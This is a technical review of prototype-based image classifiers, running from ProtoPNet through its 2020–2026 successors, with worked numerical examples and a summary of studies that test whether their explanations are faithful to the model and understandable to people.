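If the invented image were a training image of class A, it would contribute 0.02 to Clst and −0.30 to Sep. Lowering the total pulls at least one patch closer to a prototype of class A and pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of class B. The fixed negative weights also help separate the classes, by making a resemblance to one class count against the other. With them, the scores in the example would be 5.24 and −1.00.

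The labels name only the species, so nobody has to mark heads or wings. But Clst requires only that some patch be close to some prototype, and that patch may show a branch instead of the bird. Chen and colleagues found that prototypes whose nearest training patches came from several species usually showed background, and their software can remove these automatically. A background that appears mainly with one species, such as open sea behind a seabird, could pass that check, leaving the network with a prototype that identifies the species by its background.

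After this training, a prototype is a list of numbers that need not match any real image. Projection replaces it with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its class:

p ← the latent patch z, among all patches of that class's training images, with the smallest distance to p

Now the prototype is identical to a patch that the network computed from a known photograph, so a reader can look at that photograph. But moving the prototypes also changes the scores and could change the network's answers.

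Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage. It applies to an image that the network classified correctly before projection, and it makes four assumptions:

- The image patch closest to each prototype is still the closest after the prototype has moved.
- The prototypes move only a little. For some number δ between 0 and 1, a prototype of the correct class moves by at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times its distance from the image's closest patch, and that distance is at most √(1 − δ). A prototype of a wrong class moves by at most θ times its distance, minus √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ).
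- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m′.
- The final weights are 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for all others.

Under these conditions, the correct class's score can fall, and any wrong class's score can rise, by no more than

Δmax = m′ × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

If the two highest scores are at least 2Δmax apart, the prediction stays the same. In the invented case, m′ is 2. With δ = 0.5, Δmax is 1.62, so the scores have to differ by at least 3.24. They differ by 4.16, so the prediction stays the same as long as the prototypes move no further than their limits. These limits are tight, since the closest prototype of class A is √0.02 = 0.14 from the image's patch and may move by at most 0.032.

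The guarantee is weaker for the real network. With ten prototypes per class, 2Δmax is more than 13.8 for every permitted δ, even if the prototypes barely move, so the theorem covers only predictions with a wide margin. The fourth assumption also doesn't hold at the first projection, because the weights for other classes are then −0.5. The theorem also doesn't address whether a person who sees the training patch will recognise what the network encoded in the prototype.

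The remaining step adjusts only the final weights. It minimises

classification error + λ × (sum of |weight| over all links from a prototype to another class)

The penalty pushes the weights that began at −0.5 towards 0. Chen and colleagues want this because a negative weight means the model assigns a bird to one species because it does not resemble another, which is harder to follow than a positive match. With everything else fixed, the problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a minimum that is not the best one. The step also raises accuracy without changing the prototypes. The three steps can then run again in the same order.

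### Drawing a prototype

After projection, a prototype is still a list of numbers, so the software crops a picture from its source photograph to show the reader. It runs the photograph through the network, computes the similarity of each of the 49 patches to the prototype and enlarges the resulting 7 × 7 map to the size of the photograph. It then keeps the pixels with the top 5% of values and cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains them all. In a 224 × 224 image, the rectangle covers at least 2,509 pixels, about the area of a 50 × 50 square. Boxes on a new image come from the same kind of map.

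The network uses the similarity scores to classify an image, but it does not use the rectangle shown with each score. The rectangle comes from the same enlargement that produces a class activation map. As in CheXNet, a latent patch can depend on pixels far outside its own square, so a score may depend on something the rectangle leaves out. Later experiments found failures in this link between the scores and the rectangles.

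### Results on birds and cars

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that had the same convolutional layers and were trained on the same photographs, cropped to the bird. The figures are the percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Base network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
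| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two VGG networks, which were the weakest, and lowered that of the others by up to 3.5 percentage points. Except for DenseNet-121, these differences are well above the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues call the results comparable, which is fair for a new design. But the best single ordinary network reached 82.3% and the best single ProtoPNet 80.2%, so a small trade-off remained on this task.

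To close the gap, the researchers added the scores of three ProtoPNets, built on VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. The combination reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped bird images, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong opaque model that also used the crops. But combining networks usually raises accuracy whether or not they contain prototypes, and the article compares the combination with other published models, not with three ordinary networks combined in the same way. The result therefore shows that a prototype model can compete with good classifiers of its time, but it doesn't rule out that using prototypes lowers accuracy.

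Accuracy also depended on cropping the photographs to boxes that people had drawn around the birds. On full photographs, it fell from 78.0% to 72.7% for the ProtoPNet with VGG-19 and from 80.2% to 74.4% for the one with DenseNet-121. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 80.8%, compared with 84.1% for B-CNN and 86.5% for the best model in the comparison.

On photographs of 196 car models, the accuracy of single ProtoPNets was within 3 percentage points of that of their ordinary counterparts. A combination of ProtoPNets reached 91.4%, about the same as B-CNN (91.3%) and slightly below the two best competing models (92.5% and 92.8%).

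### Accuracy was measured, understanding was not

These numbers all measure the network's accuracy. Chen and colleagues also write that the network reasons in a way "qualitatively similar" to how ornithologists and physicians explain difficult cases, and that its reasoning is transparent. They ran no user study, so they did not test whether people outside the team could predict the network's answers from its prototypes, use the prototypes to spot its errors, or say what a given prototype showed.

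"This Looks Like That" supports its claim with the network's design and a number of examples. The three prototypes nearest to a Florida jay all show wings and match the bird's wing, and the three nearest to a cardinal all show heads. The paper states that the patches nearest to a prototype generally share one meaning, but it gives no count. The researchers considered an existing score that measures how well the regions a network responds to overlap with labelled concepts, but rejected it because the available labels did not cover the parts that distinguish bird species.

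ProtoPNet's final steps calculate the class scores from the similarities and their weights, so a reader who sees all of them knows exactly how they produced the scores. A Grad-CAM heatmap doesn't show this for most networks. But the earlier steps are an ordinary deep network, with 161 layers in the largest version, which determines how similar two patches are. It may match two heads because of their colour, their outline or the light on them. The network returns only one number for the match, so the viewer has to identify the patches as heads and infer why they match.

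The size of a full explanation is another problem. Rudin recommends small models partly because people can handle only about seven things at once, give or take two. The scoring sheet for one bird species has ten rows, and a full account of why that species beat the other 199 would need up to 2,000. Combining three networks raises those numbers to 30 and 6,000. In practice, a user will see only the few strongest matches, which is the kind of incomplete explanation Rudin criticises in heatmaps. It may be much better than a heatmap, since it shows an example as well as a location, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that remained to be tested.

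## Redesigns of the prototype network (2020–2026)

Most successors to ProtoPNet still compare patches of a new image with learned prototypes and add up the results. They change the number of prototypes, how the network learns them, or what the viewer sees. Most of the faults they address were apparent in the original, which needed 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species and left the viewer to guess why two patches matched.

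### Fewer prototypes

ProtoPNet gives every class its own prototypes, so two species of sparrow with similar eyes get two eye prototypes. Its separation cost also pushes the prototypes of different classes apart, even if a person would say that they show the same thing. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, therefore ignore the distance between prototypes and merge those that respond alike to the training images. For two prototypes p and q,

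likeness = 1 / (sum over training images of (similarity to p − similarity to q)²)

Suppose three images have similarities of 5, 1 and 2 to prototype p, and 4.8, 1.1 and 2.2 to prototype q. The squared differences add up to 0.09, and the likeness of p and q is the inverse of that sum, about 11. If the similarities to q were 1, 5 and 2 instead, the likeness would be about 0.03. The program takes the most alike pairs, deletes one prototype from each, lets the deleted prototype's class use the other, and adds their last-layer weights together. It then retrains the last layer and repeats the process. One merged prototype, which represented a belly brighter than the wings, replaced 18 prototypes from 17 classes.

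Merging 2,000 prototypes down to 400 lowered accuracy on birds from 79.2% to 74.7%, but a ProtoPNet trained with 400 from the start reached only 72.6%. Random merging also worked surprisingly well until half the prototypes were gone, which suggests that many contributed little.

ProtoPool, from the same group, has a common pool of prototypes from the beginning. Each class has a few slots, and training determines which prototype goes into each one, according to slides by Zielinski (2023), one of the designers. Gradients can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice of prototype, so ProtoPool uses the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which starts with a noisy mixture of prototypes in each slot and gradually hardens it into a single choice. A penalty also discourages a class from putting the same prototype in two slots.

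According to *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021), an average of 2.73 classes share each prototype in ProtoPool. ProtoPool also has a new similarity measure, which rewards a large gap between a prototype's highest response and its average response over the image. A prototype that responds equally everywhere, for instance to plain sky, therefore gets a low score. Participants in a user study rated the highlighted features as more salient with the new measure, but a person may not be able to name a salient feature, and the feature may not explain the output.

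Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaced the scoring sheet with a tree of yes-or-no tests. Their model, ProtoTree, has one prototype at each fork. If d is the distance from the prototype to the closest patch in the image, then

share sent to "present" = e^(−d)

share sent to "absent" = 1 − e^(−d)

During training, every image goes down both branches in these proportions. With a distance of 0.1 at the first fork and 2 at the second, the leaf reached by "present, then absent" receives 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.78 of the image. Each leaf holds a probability for every species, and the prediction is the average of these probabilities over all leaves, weighted by the share of the image each leaf receives.

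A tree nine levels high starts with 511 prototypes. Many leaves end up with nearly equal probabilities for all species, and removing them reduces the number of prototypes to 202 with almost no change in accuracy (82.2%). The program can then follow only the most likely path, which gives the same answer as the full tree for 99.9% of test images. A path has 8.3 tests on average and never more than nine.

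The tree is far easier to read than a sheet of 2,000 scores, but some of its tests check that a feature is absent, a kind of reasoning that ProtoPNet's designers had tried to avoid. For example, it identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. Nauta and colleagues also found that prototypes near the top of the tree, which have to divide many species into two groups, were sometimes unclear. Other prototypes showed background, and one tree used a green leaf to tell a gray catbird from a black tern because photographs of terns usually show sky or water.

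### Saying what a match is about

A prototype of a white pelican's head may stand for the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, find out by altering the image. Their program makes five versions of it, with different hues, less colour saturation, less contrast, outlines warped by a wave, or fine texture smoothed away. For each version,

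importance = similarity of the original to the prototype − similarity of the altered image

The program compares the same patch location both times. If turning a blue bird purple lowers the similarity from 5 to 2, hue has an importance of 3 for that match. To calculate hue's overall importance for a prototype, the program averages its importance across the training images, giving more weight to those that resemble the prototype. If hue has an importance of 3 in an image with a similarity of 5, and 0 in an image that lacks the part and has a similarity of 0.5, the weighted average is 15/5.5 = 2.7. A plain average would be 1.5, which would understate the importance of hue.

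For one prototype of a spotted catbird, the scores showed that texture, contrast and shape mattered and hue did not, although a viewer might assume that the network was responding to green. This explained why the network had matched the prototype to a bird of another colour. The method adds a post-hoc explanation to a model that was meant to be interpretable without one. It covers only five properties, and altering one may affect another, since smoothing away texture can also soften an edge.

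ProtoConcepts shows several training patches for each prototype instead of one. *This looks like what?*, a survey of the field by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a brown thrasher, where single patches are ambiguous but groups of patches reveal a pattern. The viewer still has to work out and name what the patches have in common.

LucidPPN has one branch for colour and another for shape and texture, so its explanation can show how much colour contributed to a match, but it doesn't separate shape from texture. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) lists LucidPPN's accuracy on birds as 81.5%, compared with 84.2% for an ordinary network of the same type.

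Seven designs were compared on two measures of explanation quality. Consistency measures whether a prototype matches the same labelled body part in different test images of its class, and stability measures whether it still does so after noise is added to the image. LucidPPN had the highest consistency, 71.2, compared with 28.3 for ProtoPNet and 9.9 for ProtoPShare. Its stability was 66.3, against ProtoPNet's 56.7. LucidPPN's training used a separate model that outlines the parts of the bird, which may account for some of its lead.

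### Prototypes that change shape

ProtoPNet shows every prototype as a rectangle, even though a bird may stretch its neck or fold its wings. Deformable ProtoPNet uses the image to compute offsets that move a prototype, so it can follow a part that has changed position.

ProtoViT applies a similar idea to vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. It breaks each prototype into smaller sub-prototypes that can match separate patches, and discards irrelevant ones. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) gives its accuracy on birds as 85.4%, compared with 86.9% for the ordinary transformer. In a test that altered parts of the image, ProtoViT's accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points, while ProtoPNet's fell by 8.2. The two models have different base networks, so flexible prototypes may not be the reason for ProtoViT's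 smaller drop.

### PIP-Net

A network may also match patches that look nothing alike to a person. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, attribute this to the training of earlier models, which pulls images of the same class towards the same prototypes. They illustrate the problem with cartoons in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. An earlier model could learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog, particularly if it has few prototypes. It would classify the cartoons correctly, but the prototype would make no sense to a person.

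PIP-Net learns which patches belong together before it learns any labels. It uses ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network, with the last layers changed to produce a 26 × 26 grid instead of 7 × 7, so each latent patch represents a smaller region. Each patch has 768 numbers, one for each possible prototype, and a softmax makes them add up to 1. A prototype is one of the network's output channels, and a value near 1 means the patch belongs to that prototype. PIP-Net has no projection step, and it illustrates a prototype by showing the training patches with the highest values for it.

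In the first stage of training, the program makes two altered versions of each image that a person would still consider alike. If z′ and z″ are the lists of numbers for the same patch in the two versions,

alignment loss = −(average over patches of log(z′ · z″))

With two prototypes, if both versions give (1, 0), the product is 1 and the loss is 0. If both give (0.5, 0.5), they agree perfectly, but the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the loss is 1.71. The loss is therefore lowest when each patch is assigned wholly to one prototype, and to the same one in both versions.

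The network could cheat by assigning every patch in every image to a single prototype, so a second loss requires it to use them all:

tanh loss = −(average over prototypes of log(tanh(total presence in the batch)))

A prototype's presence in an image is its highest value in the grid. A prototype absent from the whole batch adds a large penalty to the loss. A tiny constant in the formula keeps this penalty finite. A total presence of 1 across the batch adds 0.27 to the loss and a total of 3 adds almost nothing, so common things such as sky can appear more often than rare ones with little effect on the loss.

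In the second stage, the network also learns the classes. To score a class, it multiplies each prototype's presence by that prototype's weight for the class and adds the results. No weight can be negative. If three prototypes have presences of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 and weights of 2, 1 and 3 for a species, the species' score is 1.8 + 0.8 + 3.0 = 5.6.

During training only, the designers replace each score with log(score² + 1) before the softmax, to make explanations shorter. If three classes score 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, an ordinary softmax gives the second class 98.3%, and dropping irrelevant prototypes that support the other two would barely raise that figure. With the logarithm, the second class gets 84.6%, so lowering the other weights can still raise it substantially. More than 99% of the weights end up at zero.

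A score of zero also stays zero under this formula, which lets PIP-Net abstain. If an image contains none of the learned prototypes, every class scores close to zero. Nauta and colleagues trained a version on 37 breeds of cats and dogs and set thresholds that accepted 95% of pet photographs. This version then accepted 12.9% of bird photographs and 0.9% of car photographs. An unfamiliar breed of dog would be a harder test, because its ears and fur resemble those of the familiar breeds.

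PIP-Net classified birds with 84.3% accuracy using 495 prototypes. A typical photograph contained about ten of them, four of which were relevant to the predicted species. To check that the prototypes made sense, the designers measured purity, which is how often the ten patches that best matched a prototype contained the same labelled body part. PIP-Net scored 0.93 on test images, compared with 0.46 for ProtoPNet.

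PIP-Net's purity score depends heavily on the base network and its grid. Purity was 0.65 with ResNet-50, but fell to 0.34 when Janusz and colleagues used a 7 × 7 grid and froze most of the base network. PIP-Net also can't register how many times a part occurs, so it would fail where classes differ only in that number. On a more varied collection of 158 classes, its accuracy was 85%, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

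### Comparing results on birds

The table uses the accuracy, size and purity figures that Nauta and colleagues collected for the PIP-Net article.

| Design | Base network | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes used per image | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet-34 | 74.7% | 400 | 400 | 0.43 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 202 | 8.3 | 0.14 |
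| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 202 | 202 | 0.36 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 0.93 |

Among the four older designs, those with fewer prototypes have lower purity, as one would expect from the cartoon of the sun and the dog. Accuracy is harder to compare, because ProtoTree, which beats ProtoPNet by 3 points, also has a larger base network, pretrained on photographs of plants and animals. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.5% for ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 and 84.0% with a ResNet-50 pretrained in this way. That 3.5-point difference is enough to account for all of ProtoTree's advantage.

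Carretero and colleagues add that ProtoTree, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, like their own model, used photographs cropped to the bird. ProtoPNet's figure also depends on cropping, so these numbers probably overstate how well the designs would perform on uncropped photographs.

### Letting a person remove a prototype

ProtoPNet's automatic check for background prototypes can miss some of them. In ProtoPDebug, a person inspects the prototypes and flags those that show a shortcut. The network could learn the same shortcut again if these prototypes were only deleted, so ProtoPDebug continues training with an extra loss term that discourages this.

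The method relies on the person being right. Elhadri and colleagues warn that feedback can lower accuracy when people do not expect a feature to be useful, and that malicious feedback can corrupt the model. The method also requires prototypes that a person can judge. If one prototype stands for both a beak and a branch, neither keeping nor removing it is correct. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) adapts PIP-Net's prototypes to an individual user, on the grounds that users often find them conceptually unclear. That complaint seems to conflict with a purity of 0.93, but purity measures only whether patches show the same body part.

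### Designs from 2026

Two designs from 2026 address prototypes that collapse into one another. Jia and colleagues attribute this to neural collapse, in which a network tends to make all the latent patches of a class increasingly alike late in training. The prototypes then converge on the same average, so an explanation with ten rows shows the same evidence in every row.

Their method, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), requires the prototypes of a class to have length 1 and to be at right angles to one another. If they form the columns of a matrix U, the condition is UᵀU = I. The matrices that satisfy it make up a space called the Stiefel manifold, and the optimiser takes only steps that stay on it. The class score is

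score = sum over prototypes u of σ × (largest value of (u · f)² over all patches f)

where σ is a weight that training can reduce to exactly zero, which removes the prototype.

Suppose a patch is (3, 1). Without the condition, two prototypes could both point in its direction and each score 10. With it, prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 9 and 1, for a total of 10. But any other pair at right angles would give the same total, so training for classification alone does little to align the prototypes with a head and a wing. Jia and colleagues therefore add one penalty for responses that spread over the image and another for prototypes that respond in the same place.

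AMP starts with ten prototypes per class, and most bird photographs end up activating three. With ResNet-50 it reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for the ordinary network and 89.2% for the best opaque classifier in the comparison. When the researchers dropped the right-angle condition, accuracy fell to 85.2% and consistency fell from 76.8 to 65.0. The photographs were cropped and had twice the usual width and height, so the 88.4% doesn't belong in the table above. AMP's consistency isn't comparable with LucidPPN's 71.2 either, because Jia and colleagues report 56.0 for ProtoPNet, twice its figure in the comparison that includes LucidPPN.

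OPAL, by Carretero and colleagues, uses fixed prototypes instead of learning them. It reserves five output channels for each bird species, or 1,000 channels in total. A softmax makes the channels compete at every location, and the network keeps each channel's highest value and scales the resulting vector to length 1. It then measures the distance from this vector to a fixed point for each species, which has the value 1/√5 in that species' five channels and 0 elsewhere. The distance is 0 if all five channels respond equally and no others respond, and √(2 − 2/√5) ≈ 1.05 if only one of the five responds. The network therefore does better if it finds five kinds of evidence for a species. It needs only one stage of training with an ordinary loss.

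Competition between OPAL's channels leads them to find evidence in different places. On a scale where 100 means that all five channels peak in the same cell, OPAL scored 1.7 on birds with the competition and 77.3 without it. Its consistency score was 50.5, second to LucidPPN's, and its stability score was 75.9, second to PIP-Net's. Carretero and colleagues call the selected image patch "the exact evidence", but pixels outside the patch also have an influence.

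OPAL reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny trained in the same way. But Janusz and colleagues report 88.4% for an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny, so whether a prototype model outperforms its opaque counterpart can depend on which article's baseline is used.

ProtoQuant, their own design, leaves an existing network unchanged. It first learns a codebook, a fixed list of prototypes, by assigning each latent patch to the most similar entry and moving that entry towards the patches assigned to it. It then trains a scoring sheet like PIP-Net's on top. Its accuracy on birds was 87.6%, less than a percentage point below the ordinary network's. Most earlier designs had failed on ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes. ProtoQuant reached 77.9% there with ResNet-50, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary network.

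The accuracy depends on long explanations. When Janusz and colleagues allowed only ten prototypes per bird species, accuracy dropped to 67.2%, although further training brought it back to 86.1%. Purity was 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's.

### Why post-hoc methods remain more common

In the 2026 version of their survey, Elhadri and colleagues started from 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet and kept 53, published in 17 leading venues between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 42 deal with images. The number of papers per year rose until 2023 and fell in 2024 and 2025. The counting method may explain part of the drop, since four of the five surveys in the collection appeared in 2023 and newer work may not cite ProtoPNet. Elhadri and colleagues also suggest that the difficulty of the open problems has slowed the field.

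Researchers give several reasons why prototype models have not displaced post-hoc methods. The models are often less accurate than opaque ones, and training them involves several stages and many settings. Two runs on the same data can produce different prototypes. Most of the models are designed for small images with a single label, whereas a mammogram has millions of pixels and a patient may have several conditions. There is also no agreed way to measure the quality of the explanations. A post-hoc method avoids the training problems because, as Rymarczyk and colleagues point out, it requires no change to the network.

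ProtoQuant and OPAL reduce the loss of accuracy and the amount of training needed. The main objection in the survey is about what the prototypes mean. Because the networks learn them without being told what any part is, Elhadri and colleagues conclude that these models "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice". They propose combining prototypes with named concepts and letting people add, remove or reweight them.

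## Tests of prototype explanations, against the model and with people (2021–2026)

A person who reads a ProtoPNet explanation assumes that a high similarity score means a visible resemblance. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, wrote the assumption down as an equivalence:

a ProtoPNet finds two patches alike ⇔ a person finds them alike

They argue that the explanation is of little use unless the network and a person judge similarity on the same grounds. Otherwise, the person could understand a match only by interpreting the latent patches, which come from an ordinary opaque network. They then looked for patches that the network matches but people don't, and for the reverse.

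### A head on a stomach

For the left-to-right direction, they took photographs that the network classified correctly and in which, say, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head. A program then searched for small changes to the pixels that would increase

average similarity to the prototype at a chosen wrong place − average similarity at the original place

It took 40 steps and never changed a pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, which is too little for a person to notice. In one printed example, the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received. The network still named the right species, so an accuracy test would not have detected the problem.

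The researchers tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs, counting a success if they could move any of a photograph's five best-matching prototypes. They succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 base network and on 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training the networks on deliberately disturbed images cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but it also cut accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% for the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the ResNet-34.

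This result is the reverse of the one in the Grad-CAM experiments, where altering a photograph changed the predicted class but not the map. It is less clear how worrying the result is, since crafted noise causes errors in most image networks and no camera produces it by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves call this half of their findings "not overly surprising". The result shows that closeness in latent space does not guarantee a resemblance, but not how often ordinary photographs produce one without the other.

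### Compressed photographs

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the other direction without an attacker. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, saved those species' images with heavy JPEG compression and left the rest unchanged. Training images collected from two sources could differ in a similar way. The team trained three networks on the mixture and tested each one twice.

| Base network | Accuracy, test images compressed in the same way | Accuracy, original test images |
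|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The networks had learned to use compression as a shortcut because it halves the list of candidate species. For a compressed photograph, the sheet showed a sensible match between similar-looking parts of two birds. When the researchers fed in the original version, which a person can barely tell from the compressed one, the similarity to that prototype dropped sharply and other prototypes ranked highest. The match had depended heavily on compression, but a reader could not have known this from the sheet. Heatmaps also do not reveal the influence of properties that cover the whole image, such as a brown tint.

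When the researchers compressed training images at random, so that compression no longer predicted the species, accuracy on the original photographs recovered to 76–78%. The scores also became steadier, but some of the problem remained.

Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but do not dispute that prototype explanations are useful in general. They point out that anyone can see a bird's stomach is not its head, but they expect the flaw to matter more in medical images, where people are worse at noticing a bad match. Their experiments covered only ProtoPNet and bird images.

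### The rectangle and the pixels behind it

ProtoPNet's boxes can also be misleading even when the match is sound. The method places them by assuming that each cell of the similarity grid describes the part of the photograph underneath it, but a single cell can depend on the entire image.

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, use a small example to prove that the assumption that each cell in a network's output grid matches the same area of the image has no general basis. Their image is 3 × 3 and blank except for its top left pixel. It passes through two filters that each copy a value one place down and to the right. The second filter moves two pixels at a time, so the output is a 2 × 2 grid, and its only active cell is at the bottom right. Enlarging the grid gives a map that highlights the bottom right of the image, although the activation came entirely from the top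 left pixel. Trained networks don't usually shift images like this, so the example shows only that such an error is possible.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested how much a prototype's match depends on pixels outside the box shown as its explanation. They call this problem spatial misalignment. The group includes designers of ProtoPShare and ProtoPool, so the criticism comes from inside the field. For each test photograph of a bird, their program finds the prototype with the strongest match and draws the usual box. It then alters only pixels outside the box, in whatever way most reduces the match. If the box contained all the evidence, the match would not weaken.

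The table shows how much of the similarity disappeared, how far the box moved (the share of the two boxes' combined area that only one of them covers) and how accuracy changed. TesNet is a variant that measures how far a patch points in a prototype's direction instead of the distance between them.

| Design | Similarity lost | Box moved | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Similarity lost with the remedy |
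|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% | 1.7% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% | 1.7% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% | 8.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% | 0.1% |

Changing parts of the image that ProtoPNet's explanation leaves out lowered its best match score by nearly a quarter. An average of about 13 prototypes from wrong species then ranked above the original one. With a VGG-16 base network, whose cells cover less of the image, the score fell by only 7.0%.

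The remedy changes training in two ways. The program covers random rectangles of half the images with grey or noise. It also runs each image through the network a second time with everything outside the box blanked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. The second run adds about 40% to the training time. ProtoPNet's explanations became better aligned while its ordinary accuracy stayed the same (76.5%). TesNet did best with the random covering alone. As in the head-on-the-stomach example, the benchmark uses worst-case changes, so its figures measure how much the surroundings *can* matter. An ordinary change of background, such as a different hedge, might affect the match far less.

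In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) used a simpler test. They deleted the pixels that a map ranks highest, up to 2% of the image, and measured the change in the similarity score. On their scale, 200 means that deletion has no effect, and lower numbers mean a more faithful map. For ProtoTree on birds, the model's own map scored 196, so deleting the pixels it highlights barely changed the similarity score. SmoothGrad scored 181. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which passes the similarity score back through the network layer by layer, scored 153. For a ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, the gap was smaller, with 78 for the model's own map and 62 for PRP, perhaps because the photographs were cropped to the bird and almost any highlighted region would fall on it.

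In ProtoTree's own maps, 35.4% of its prototypes showed background instead of a bird, compared with 0.5%, a single prototype, in the PRP maps. Some of the leaves and branches that people had found in ProtoTree's explanations may therefore have been errors in the maps, which missed the bird the network was using. Gautam and colleagues had earlier found that the same imprecise mapping could also hide a real shortcut, such as a watermark. The exact share of background prototypes still depends on the mapping method (it was 8.7% with SmoothGrad), but PRP did better on the deletion test.

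Wolf and colleagues proposed a different repair, ProtoPFaith, based on Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are pixels, and a pixel's share is the average change in the score when it joins the pixels already visible:

share of pixel i = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (score with S and i − score with S)

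where n is the number of pixels. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the score is 0 with both hidden, 2 with only A visible, 1 with only B and 5 with both. A adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is 3. B adds 1 or 3, so its share is 2. The shares add up to 5, the whole score, and a pixel that never changes anything gets 0. ProtoPNet's enlarged maps have neither property.

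An exact calculation would have to cover every possible set of pixels, so ProtoPFaith approximates it. It also drops the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity formula. Wolf and colleagues tested both methods on birds, dogs and chest X-rays, with five base networks, by disturbing pixels in the order given by each map. They report that ProtoPFaith's maps scored more than 1,000 times better than ProtoPNet's. Xu-Darme and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet's maps scored worse, but by a modest margin, so the size of the advantage must depend heavily on how the maps are scored.

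Both repairs are post-hoc explanations. ProtoPNet was presented as an alternative to such methods, but it needs one to show where its matches come from.

### How many matches settle an answer

Even if the boxes were perfect, a user would see only the few strongest matches out of hundreds or thousands. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, asked whether those few are enough to justify the answer. They illustrate the problem with an invented network that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. The names in the table are for the reader's convenience, since a real network wouldn't supply them.

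| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first bird | Similarity, second bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying and adding gives the first bird 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network answers "royal". The second bird gets 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network answers "emperor". But both birds' strongest match is the royal's beak, with a similarity of 8, so an explanation that shows only this match would be the same for both answers.

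Soria and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if the model must give the same answer for every image that fits it. When the explanation is a list of the prototypes that match the image most strongly, any prototype not on the list has a similarity between 0 and the lowest value listed. A program can therefore test sufficiency by setting each missing similarity to whichever end of that range helps the rival class most, then checking whether the answer stays the same.

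With only the royal's beak on the list, the first three prototypes could all be as high as 8 and the crests could be 0. Emperor would then get 216 points and royal 120, so the list is not sufficient. If the list also includes the second strongest match, the emperor's neck patch at 3, no remaining match can exceed 3. The worst case is then 81 points for emperor and 95 for royal, so the answer cannot change. The neck patch is evidence for the other species, but it belongs in the explanation because the reader has to know how weak that evidence is.

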